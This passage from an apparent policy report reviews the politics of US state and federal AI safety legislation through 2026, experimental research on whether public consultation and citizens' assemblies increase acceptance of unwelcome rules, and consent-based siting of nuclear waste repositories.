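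Polls found that most voters disagreed with the bill's opponents. The Future of Life Institute (2024) publicised a July survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in which 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In another AIPI survey, *Poll*, 65% supported it and only 23% thought it went too far and should be less strict. AIPI favours regulation, so its third survey is more convincing because Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI, helped to write the questions. The survey described the board and the lawsuits to 1,018 likely voters and gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in favour and 25% against.

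Support stayed close to the earlier results when the survey described a new state board, although strong distrust of the enforcer should have lowered it. The survey did find suspicion of concentrated power, but its question was about big technology companies. About 31% worried mainly about power in those companies' hands, while 54% worried more about criminals and other bad actors using AI.

Support for SB 1047 was less firm than the headline figure suggests. When the pollster named prominent people on each side, 48% sided with the bill's supporters and 33% with its critics. Most respondents had probably never thought about the bill before, and months of advertising against it might have changed more minds than one paragraph in a survey did.

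### What California removed to get a law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and a new bill, SB 53, drew on their report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the ways legislators then narrowed it "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the annual revenue at which the heaviest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.
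- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.
- They removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. KQED reported the signing under the headline "Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes."

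Some of these changes address reasonable fears of overreach. The higher revenue threshold spares start-ups, and limiting the attorney general's discretion addresses the worry that officials will keep widening their own powers. Dropping the audits and cutting the fine mainly helped the largest companies. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), still objected to the narrower law, SB 53. They said it should concern "model risk, not developer size", because a small company could also build a dangerous model. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 but signed SB 53 anyway. Anthropic, which had sought changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical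 mandates".

California's SB 53 requires less of AI companies than most Californians wanted. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state and found that majorities put safety ahead of innovation and thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems. SB 53 makes companies explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but it sets no standard for the assessment.

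Public support was high in both years, so it can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The second bill had different contents, and at least one leading company had changed its position. Newsom's experts may also have convinced him, and nobody knows whether he would have signed a stronger bill if the industry had not gotten involved.

Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. They set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California was creating its own auditing regime before national standards existed, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials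 to carry out parts of them about a year early.

Organised supporters of AI rules can win too. On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed laws on AI at work, including one that stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes the head of the state's union federation as saying workers had demanded such rules.

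### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and her office gave the new maximums as $1 million and $3 million. As in California, the cuts favoured the companies that would pay the fines.

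Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (Reed, 2026) reports that other critics said the law harms innovation and "picks winners".

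Legislators kept the audits but clarified who could carry them out, added protection for company secrets, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and delayed the main duties by a year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. He blamed Congress's inaction on members "captive to special interests", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

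| Law | Independent audits | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | $1 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | One, when a developer becomes large enough | $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year | $3 million | Some duties start in January 2027, audits in January 2028 |

TechNet questioned whether auditors can judge safety fairly, which is a kind of distrust of the enforcer. But TechNet represents technology executives. Legislators in both parties felt safe voting for the bill, which would be odd if many of their constituents feared it.

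### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is a useful test because here the industry needed Congress to act. To get preemption, companies have to win at every stage, rather than at the single stage needed to stop a bill.

Supporters of a federal freeze on state AI laws have not managed to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. Republicans revived the idea in November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year version (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

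President Trump tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. None of this is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Still, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

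The industry's main argument is that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive and confusing. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about faster AI adoption. The fragmentation argument has some public support. In AIPI's September 2024 survey, 34% of Californians thought only the federal government should regulate AI, but 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing.

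Utah offers an unusually direct comparison of officials and voters. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, then beat a sitting senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but writing the bill didn't keep him from winning the Republican primary. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

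As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

### The White House Accord and the European delay

In September 2026, according to Axios, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That amounts to asking people to trust one official without any rules, so his own objection to rules has little to do with fear of powerful officials.

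Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies were willing to promise outside audits. Illinois will require them, and its attorney general can fine a company that breaks the law. Quinnipiac's September survey suggests that the public wanted this kind of legal enforcement.

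The European Union postponed rules it had already passed. Its AI Act was due to impose duties from August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. An amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. Their complaint was reasonable, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The multinational survey that Social Europe described had no question about a delay, so it can't show whether people would have objected to waiting for the standards.

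### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) wants stricter ones and is funded in part by Anthropic and Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won.

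Those totals are weak evidence of public opinion, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, who lost a congressional primary in June. But Public First spent more, $15 million, to support him, and voters in one district may have had many reasons to prefer his opponent.

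The victory also hurt the winning side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and that the industry's super PACs changed tactics as a backlash grew in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

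Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote major state AI laws, won seats in Congress. Both are Democrats, and their party did so well that AI may not have decided their races. But voters who feared imposed rules mostly didn't punish the people who wrote them. Campaigns treated suspicion of AI companies as more useful than suspicion of rules. Senator Jon Ossoff, who won easily in Georgia, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of extinction.

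AI also seems to have mattered more to voters than before. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. AI had come last among voters' concerns in the September poll for Bores's organisation. The two results are hard to compare, though, because a voter can call several issues major factors and the exit poll combined AI with data centres.

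Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so supporters of a federal AI law would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto from Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House members. Opponents can therefore stop a federal law without persuading most of the public or even most of Congress.

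### Which explanation fits best?

Lobbying, helped by low public attention, is the explanation that best fits the record. California's legislators openly narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' complaints, and Illinois passed a stricter audit rule when two leading developers supported it. But lobbying has limits. The industry failed to win preemption, and spending on lobbying is much more effective at preserving existing rules than at changing them.

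Distrust of the enforcer is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Support for SB 1047 held up when a pollster described the new state board, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, distrust of government made little difference to support for regulation.

The evidence can't clearly separate the effect of AI's low priority among voters from the effect of lobbying. In 2026 voters became more worried about AI, while the industry's super PACs pulled back and OpenAI backed mandatory national rules. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, any of these changes could be the cause, and so could the change of majority. A better test would be a law that gained public attention while the companies remained united against it.

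Suspicion may also keep some rules from being proposed at all. Legislators rarely propose identity checks for chatbot users or routine inspections of offices, perhaps because they expect an outcry, so there are no votes or polls to show how many people object. Bloomington's mayor objected on surveillance grounds when she vetoed her city's ban, but her veto doesn't show what residents thought.

A survey experiment could describe the same ban to everyone but randomly vary who enforces it and what the enforcers may search. Until someone runs one, broad support for audits of a few large companies is weak evidence that people would accept inspectors with the power to shut down a data centre.

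## Does being consulted make people accept rules they dislike?

Consulting people usually makes them think a decision was made more fairly, but it does much less to make them accept a decision they dislike. In most experiments on this, people cared far more about getting the result they wanted than about how the authorities reached it. A citizens' assembly can make an unwelcome decision a little easier to accept, mainly for people who distrust politicians and mainly when the government follows the assembly's advice.

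### Procedural fairness theory

The idea that a fair procedure makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept comes from research on legal disputes. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker put people through mock disputes under different rules. People were more satisfied with a verdict, even one that went against them, if they had been able to present their side. The psychologist Tom Tyler later applied the idea to the police and the courts, arguing that people obey more willingly when they think officials have listened to them and treated them with respect.

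According to the theory, people who think a procedure was fair feel some obligation to accept the result. Researchers therefore measure both procedure acceptance, which is how fair and acceptable people find the way a decision was made, and decision acceptance, which is how much they accept the decision itself. For example, an AI start-up owner who agrees that a regulator listened to everyone but still thinks its new licence is a terrible rule would have high procedure acceptance and low decision acceptance.

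Much of the early research concerned decisions about one person, such as a police stop or a refused building permit, where the person affected could argue their own case. When a government consults on a national policy, most citizens only learn that somebody else was heard, so there is less reason to expect them to feel obliged to accept the result.

### A packaging rule in Belgium

In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) invented a rule and a news story about it to test whether consultation affects both kinds of acceptance. In the story, the European Environment Agency proposed that all food packaging be organic from 2020 to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Companies would have to change how they made packaging, and shoppers might pay more.

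The story had five versions, which differed only in whom the agency had consulted. In one, it consulted nobody. In three others, it used a closed advisory committee made up of business groups, citizen groups or both. In the last, it held a public consultation open to anyone. Each participant read one version, chosen at random. The participants were 2,138 members of a Belgian online panel and 228 company leaders whom such a rule would directly affect, from food processing, packaging, shops, restaurants and hotels.

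Readers then answered three questions about how the agency made the decision and three about the rule itself. Beyers and Arras converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1. The table shows readers' average acceptance of the procedure.

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
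| Anyone who wished to take part | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens rated the mixed committee about a point higher than no consultation on the original seven-point scale. They rated a committee of business groups no better than consulting nobody, which is a bad sign for AI rules that governments negotiate only with AI companies. Company leaders also gave the mixed committee the highest average rating, though its lead over the business committee and the open consultation could be due to chance. Citizens found even the mixed committee only tolerable, rating it at about the midpoint of the scale.

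No form of consultation changed acceptance of the packaging rule by a statistically significant amount in either group. When the agency consulted nobody, acceptance averaged about 0.71 among citizens and 0.60 among company leaders. For citizens, the estimate is precise enough that an effect of the mixed committee larger than about 0.04 is unlikely. The company sample was so small that the study could have missed an effect of 0.10. Only 4.4% of invited companies took part, and those that did may have been unusually interested in regulation.

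The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of consultation. In a pilot, the "nobody" version didn't mention who was involved, and readers complained that they couldn't judge the procedure, so Beyers and Arras rewrote it to state that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part. Real news stories often leave out how an agency reached its decision, and readers may not object to a lack of consultation they never learn about.

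### Why the correlation is not an effect of consulting

Citizens who rated the procedure highly also tended to accept the rule, and the link was stronger on the political right, where people were less keen on regulation. Beyers and Arras described this with an equation in which *P* is procedure acceptance and *R* is political position, from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right:

$$\text{decision acceptance} = 0.68 + 0.33P - 0.36R + 0.36PR$$

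Each extra unit of procedure acceptance goes with 0.33 more decision acceptance at the far left, where *R* is 0, and 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69 more at the far right, where *R* is 1. The mixed committee raised procedure acceptance by an estimated 0.17 (the averages in the table differ by 0.16 because of rounding). That increase goes with about 0.06 more decision acceptance at the far left and 0.12 more at the far right.

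| Citizen | Predicted acceptance of the rule if *P* = 0.35 | If *P* = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Far right | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The equation shows that people who liked the procedure also accepted the rule, but not that consulting people wins over opponents of regulation. The experiment randomly assigned which story each person read, not how much they liked the procedure. Supporters of the packaging rule may rate any procedure that produced it favorably, and opponents may decide that the agency must have cheated. Trust in European agencies could also raise both ratings.

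The experiment offers a good test of whether accepting a procedure makes people accept its decision. Across all citizens, each additional unit of procedure acceptance went with about 0.51 units more decision acceptance. The mixed committee raised procedure acceptance by about 0.17, so if this relationship were causal, it should have raised acceptance of the rule by about 0.09 (0.17 × 0.51). The observed change was roughly zero, and the estimate makes even an effect less than half the predicted size unlikely.

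Beyers and Arras warn against reading the link as causal, although they write in their summary that procedural legitimacy "increases decision acceptance" among people who dislike regulation. They also note that most respondents already liked the rule, which limits how much a procedure could increase acceptance. The right-wing pattern may still be real, but showing it would require a larger experiment on people who oppose a rule. Among company leaders, political position did not detectably affect the link.

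### How much does winning matter?

In most studies that vary both, whether people got the decision they wanted affects their acceptance of it much more than how the decision was made. In 28 experiments cited by Beyers and Arras, Swedish researchers asked people what they wanted, then randomly varied the procedure and, in most of the experiments, the result.

Some experiments used imaginary decisions. In one, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station read that their municipality had either banned religious symbols in schools or decided not to, and that the decision had been made by referendum or by expert administrators. Other experiments used real decisions about money. Researchers gave each school class the equivalent of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class decided. The table shows four of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

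| What the researchers varied | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, on religious symbols | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Referendum instead of elected councillors, on a ban on begging | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.42 |
| Students discuss the money before an expert decides | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Students hold a fair vote instead of a rigged one | 0.14 | 0.25 |

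The begging experiment is the most representative because it used 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited panel and a question Swedes were arguing about at the time. Getting the preferred result raised ratings by about 2.5 points on the original seven-point scale, while holding a referendum raised them by less than a fifth of a point.

In theory, a procedure increases acceptance by making people see the decision process as fairer. The overall effect is small, even though both steps are fairly large, because it is the product of the two. At the railway station, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance, which gives an effect of about 0.11 (0.285 × 0.378). In 25 of the 27 main experiments, winning also made people think the procedure was fairer, so asking them after a decision whether the process was fair partly measures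 whether they won.

The third row comes closest to ordinary consultation. Students who could discuss the options before an expert decided thought the process was fairer than students who had no discussion, but they were no more willing to accept the result. Only 118 students took part, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Acceptance did fall in the rigged vote, where the experimenters made a class vote again because they favoured the option that had lost. People may resent an openly unfair procedure even if they take a fair one for granted.

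In two survey experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Having influence over the decision generally did not make it seem more legitimate to them. Arnesen takes this as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that people would rather have little to do with political decisions.

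A government still can't give everyone the outcome they want on a question like whether to ban superintelligence, so even a small gain in acceptance among the losers would be useful. The Swedish researchers also acknowledge that fair procedures could build trust in authorities over many years, an effect that an experiment about a single decision would miss.

### What if the government ignores an assembly?

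In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. They then asked each person to imagine that the country had decided the opposite of what they wanted. The study covered only unwelcome decisions because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made.

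A third of the respondents read that no citizens' assembly had met. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the policy they opposed and the country had followed its advice. The rest read that an assembly had taken their side and the country had overruled it. Half of each group read that parliament had made the final decision, and the other half read that voters had made it in a referendum.

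The table shows losers' average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, of the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision. The averages are calculated from the published regression estimates.

| Assembly | Who decided | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parliament | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Met, but parliament overruled it | Parliament | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Met, and parliament followed it | Parliament | 5.9 | 6.3 |
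| None | Voters | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Met, but voters overruled it | Voters | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Met, and voters followed it | Voters | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Averaged over both ways of deciding, an assembly whose advice the country followed raised fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58. An assembly that the country overruled raised fairness by 0.45 points and acceptance by only 0.14, and the effect on acceptance could easily be chance. So if a country repealed a ban on superintelligence against an assembly's advice, someone who wanted to keep the ban would probably accept the repeal no more readily than if there had been no assembly.

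A referendum helped more than an assembly. It raised acceptance by 1.17 points, and adding an assembly to a referendum raised it by at most about another third of a point. The referendum's effect is large compared with the one in the Swedish begging experiment. The difference may be partly because the Irish are used to referendums, and partly because the Irish experiment included only people on the losing side.

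The Irish and Belgian results are easier to reconcile. On the Belgian scale, the Irish gain of 0.58 points from an assembly whose recommendations were followed would be about 0.06, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.09. The Belgian estimate for a mixed committee was about zero, with a range that reached 0.04. Most people in the Belgian average liked the rule, so the average could hide a small benefit among those who disliked it. Both figures are small next to the 0.42 that Swedes gained from getting the policy they wanted on begging.

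Germann and colleagues found that people were equally likely to change their minds about basic income in all six groups, so persuasion by the assembly doesn't explain why the losers accepted the decision more readily. They may have taken the assembly's agreement with parliament as a sign that politicians hadn't simply arranged the decision among themselves, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

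Ignoring an assembly can also be risky. In a similar Belgian experiment on transport policy, people reacted worse when the government rejected both of an assembly's recommendations than when it rejected one, and ignoring an assembly could make a decision seem less legitimate than not holding one. In practice, governments often reject recommendations. The French government rejected 53% of its climate assembly's recommendations and modified another 37%, according to Germann and colleagues. Participants in these experiments didn't see a government ignore one assembly after another, so the results can't show how long people's patience would last.

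The Irish result should also worry anyone who suspects companies of consulting for show. Even an assembly that changed nothing made the process look somewhat fairer, so a company or government could gain that benefit by publicising a consultation and then doing what it had already planned.

### Who cares how a decision was made?

An Irish assembly improved ratings of the process among people who distrusted politicians. People with high political trust rated the process about the same whether or not an assembly had met, even when the country followed its advice. A referendum also raised ratings more among distrustful people, but it raised them slightly among trusting people too.

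Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, found something similar in South Korea. They told 2,083 adults about two imaginary local decisions, one to spend more on a public park and one to merge schools as pupil numbers fell. Each person was randomly assigned to read either that the authorities had decided without the public or that the decision had come out of consultation with a citizens' forum.

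The forum raised people's ratings of how legitimate, fair and appropriate the process was on both issues, whether they liked the policy or opposed it. The effect was much stronger among those who thought politicians were self-serving and out of touch, and minimal among those who didn't. Opponents of the decision responded more strongly than supporters on the school merger, but less strongly on the park. Kim and colleagues suggest this depended on who had more to lose, but they admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

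The Korean experiment is good evidence about whether people accept a procedure, but it doesn't show whether they accept the resulting decision, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask whether people would accept the park or the merger. They left that question out partly because obedience is hard to measure with an imaginary decision. The other surveys have the same problem. A person gives up nothing by clicking "willing to accept" about basic income, whereas a company that accepts a real ban on superintelligence gives up billions.

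These results suggest that consultation could matter more for AI than for packaging, since few Americans trust AI companies and many trust neither party to handle AI well. But distrustful people are also the most likely to suspect that a consultation is a sham. In most of these experiments, respondents had no reason to doubt the description they read, whereas a real assembly on AI would have critics accusing its organisers of bias.

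The organisers may not need to choose participants by lottery to win public acceptance. Jacobs and Kaufmann's *The right kind of participation?* found that people rated a process with a randomly selected assembly as more legitimate than one with no participation, but no more legitimate than one in which citizens put themselves forward. In two of the Swedish experiments, choosing representatives by lottery rather than election made no significant difference to how far people accepted the result. A lottery still has a purpose, because volunteers may give different advice from a cross-section of the public.

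### How much power do onlookers want an assembly to have?

People dislike seeing an assembly ignored, without necessarily wanting it to have the final say. In May 2019, a researcher in Stuttgart asked 167 university students to compare pairs of imaginary assemblies in a conjoint experiment. The assemblies varied at random in size, how members joined, how they met, how large a majority they reached and what happened to their conclusions. The issue was either a home for asylum seekers or a rise in waste charges.

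Students preferred an assembly that advised elected officials, followed by one whose proposal went to a referendum, and liked one that made binding decisions least. They also preferred groups of 500 to groups of 20, and rated random selection about half a point higher than self-selection on a seven-point scale. That last preference is stronger than any Jacobs and Kaufmann found, perhaps because seeing two assemblies side by side draws attention to how they differ.

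These answers support Lafont's view that an assembly shouldn't bind people who took no part in it. The half of the students who also read arguments for and against some of the features favoured the alternatives to binding decisions even more. Getting the result they wanted mattered too, but less than the assembly's powers and its size.

Students in Stuttgart do not represent the public well. Most had a social science background, just over half already knew about assemblies of this kind, and some may have come across Lafont's argument in class. They also rated how justified each assembly was, not whether they would accept a decision that went against them. Still, the Irish results support a similar design, because people on the losing side were most willing to accept the outcome when an assembly gave advice and voters made the decision.

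### Participants and onlookers

Taking part in an assembly changes people more than hearing about one. Germann and colleagues cite studies in which participants became better informed, relied less on reasoning that protected their existing opinions, and felt that others had taken their views seriously. Some also gained trust in politics. The 29-point shift in the 2026 food assembly was also a change among people who took part.

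Assemblies have so few participants that even if every one of them changed their mind, it would barely affect public opinion. To make a national rule acceptable, assemblies have to influence people who only hear about them, and the Irish and Korean experiments are the better guide to that effect.

Those experiments probably overstate how much onlookers would notice. Respondents read a description of the process and gave their opinion moments later. Even so, 22% of the Irish respondents couldn't say whether an assembly had been involved, and 34% of those who had read about one couldn't recall what it recommended. The results were similar among people who remembered everything correctly. Outside an experiment, many people would never have heard of the assembly. About a third of Irish voters had not heard of their national Citizens' Assembly, which had dealt with abortion, even though assemblies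 have had more publicity in Ireland than in most countries.

A referendum has an advantage here because any voter can take part, which turns many onlookers into participants.

### Would consultation make AI rules more acceptable?

None of these experiments concerned an AI rule, so they don't show how people would react to a superintelligence ban after a consultation. In the two closest AI studies, Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether governments or technology firms wrote a rule, but not whether they consulted the public, and Anthis and colleagues asked people how fairly an AI agent had represented them, but did not ask whether they would obey a policy they had argued against.

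Consultation may do less to make people accept rules on AI. Some people think superintelligence could kill their children and others think it could cure their cancer, and a fair hearing would do little to make up for either loss. Earlier research also suggests that procedures matter little to people with strong moral convictions about an outcome. However, the Irish losers responded about equally whether their opinions on basic income were strong or weak and whether or not they thought the issue important. Basic income is a serious issue, but it carries no risk of extinction, so this result may not apply to superintelligence.

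Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking people whether they want superintelligence banned, telling each of them that the decision went the other way, and randomly varying whether they are told that an assembly had met and that the government had followed its advice. If the effect were as large as the 0.58 points in Ireland and opinions varied as much as they did there, about 310 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need to analyse supporters and opponents of a ban separately, because someone who expects to die if the ban fails may react quite differently from someone who expects to lose a medicine if it passes.

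## What happened when other technologies were regulated with and without the public?

Public involvement has helped some decisions about disputed technologies last, but seldom by itself. In the successful cases, people usually also had the power to refuse, an offer of money, experience of the policy, or good reason to trust the authorities. The table compares five cases and splits nuclear waste in two because the United States handled it so differently from Finland, Sweden and Canada.

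| What was decided | Who was asked, and when | Could they refuse? | How opinion moved | Did the decision last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste sites in Finland, Sweden and Canada | Possible host communities, before the final choice | Yes | Stayed favourable in the chosen towns | So far, though Canada's site is still under review |
| Nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The state, after Congress had settled on the site | Congress could overrule it | Most Nevadans stayed opposed | No |
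| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain | Anyone who joined a debate in 2003 | No | Participants grew warier | Ministers approved one crop, but nobody grew it |
| Embryo research in Britain | A committee from 1982, then Parliament | Only through Parliament | MPs went from opposing it to supporting it | Yes |
| Stockholm's congestion charge | Voters, after a seven-month trial | Yes, in the city itself | Support roughly doubled | Yes |
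| Climate measures in France | 150 citizens chosen by lottery, after protests | No | Most proposals polled well | The government rejected or changed most of them |

### How does consent-based siting work?

Consent-based siting means looking for a community willing to host a hazardous facility, instead of picking a place and overruling local objections. It is the closest working model of governing a dangerous technology by consent. Canada's version has four main steps.

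1. Volunteering. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which Canada's nuclear power companies fund, invited communities to come forward. Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in northwestern Ontario, was the first to do so, in 2010, according to NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area*.
2. Independent advice. Communities can get money to hire their own experts, so that they don't have to rely on the developer's. Sweden did this most thoroughly, using an industry-financed fund to pay municipalities, and for many years environmental groups too, to review the plans. Finnish municipalities did without independent experts.
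3. A right to withdraw. A Canadian community may leave at any point until it signs a final agreement, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Consent-Based Approach for Site Selection*.
4. A vote. NWMO's *Township of Ignace confirms it is a willing host community* describes a ballot open to residents aged 16 and over. A committee of volunteers then considered the result and advised the council, which made the decision.

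About 77% of voters in Ignace were in favour of hosting the nuclear waste project. In South Bruce, a farming area in southern Ontario that was also a candidate, only 51.2% voted yes, a margin of 78 votes, according to Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024).

A community that agrees to one step isn't committed to the next. When the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community near Ignace, voted yes in November 2024, it said it was agreeing to further environmental and technical study, not approving the project. The NWMO chose the Ignace area later that month.

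### Finland and Sweden

In Finland, the waste company Posiva studied four sites and found them all geologically suitable, so it could let local acceptance help decide. It chose Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power plant. Finnish law gave the municipality a veto, but its council voted 20 to 7 in January 2000 not to use it. The national government agreed that December, and Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001, according to the OECD NEA's *Stepwise decision making* (2020).

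The decision has stood for more than 25 years. In October 2026 the government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a repository for used nuclear fuel. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the safety regulator must still inspect the site before any fuel goes in, and that Posiva has not given a start date.

Local protests against test drilling halted Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site in 1985. The waste company SKB later wrote to municipalities across the country asking for volunteers, and two remote northern ones, Storuman and Malå, let it carry out preliminary studies. Both then voted no in referendums, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and SKB left.

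SKB then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. Beyond Nuclear's *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories* (2025) reports that two of the three places SKB approached agreed to further investigation. SKB chose one of them, Östhammar, in 2009. NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020) reports that Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions. In a local poll that year, 82% of respondents supported the repository.

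The environmental group MKG reports in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that some dissatisfied councillors asked why the council wouldn't wait for the results of an experiment on the materials meant to contain the waste. Swedish law also lets the government override a municipality's veto if a repository is vital to the country and no better site exists, but the government never had to use this power. It approved the project in January 2022, and construction began three years later.

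### Who consents along the road to Ignace?

Canada's host communities agreed, but trucks or trains would have to carry the waste across other people's land. The Anishinabek Nation (2026), which represents First Nations across much of Ontario, refused to consent to this transport. It cited the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which states should not store hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without free, prior and informed consent. Canada's siting rules require the organisers to address the concerns of people along the route, but don't give those people a veto.

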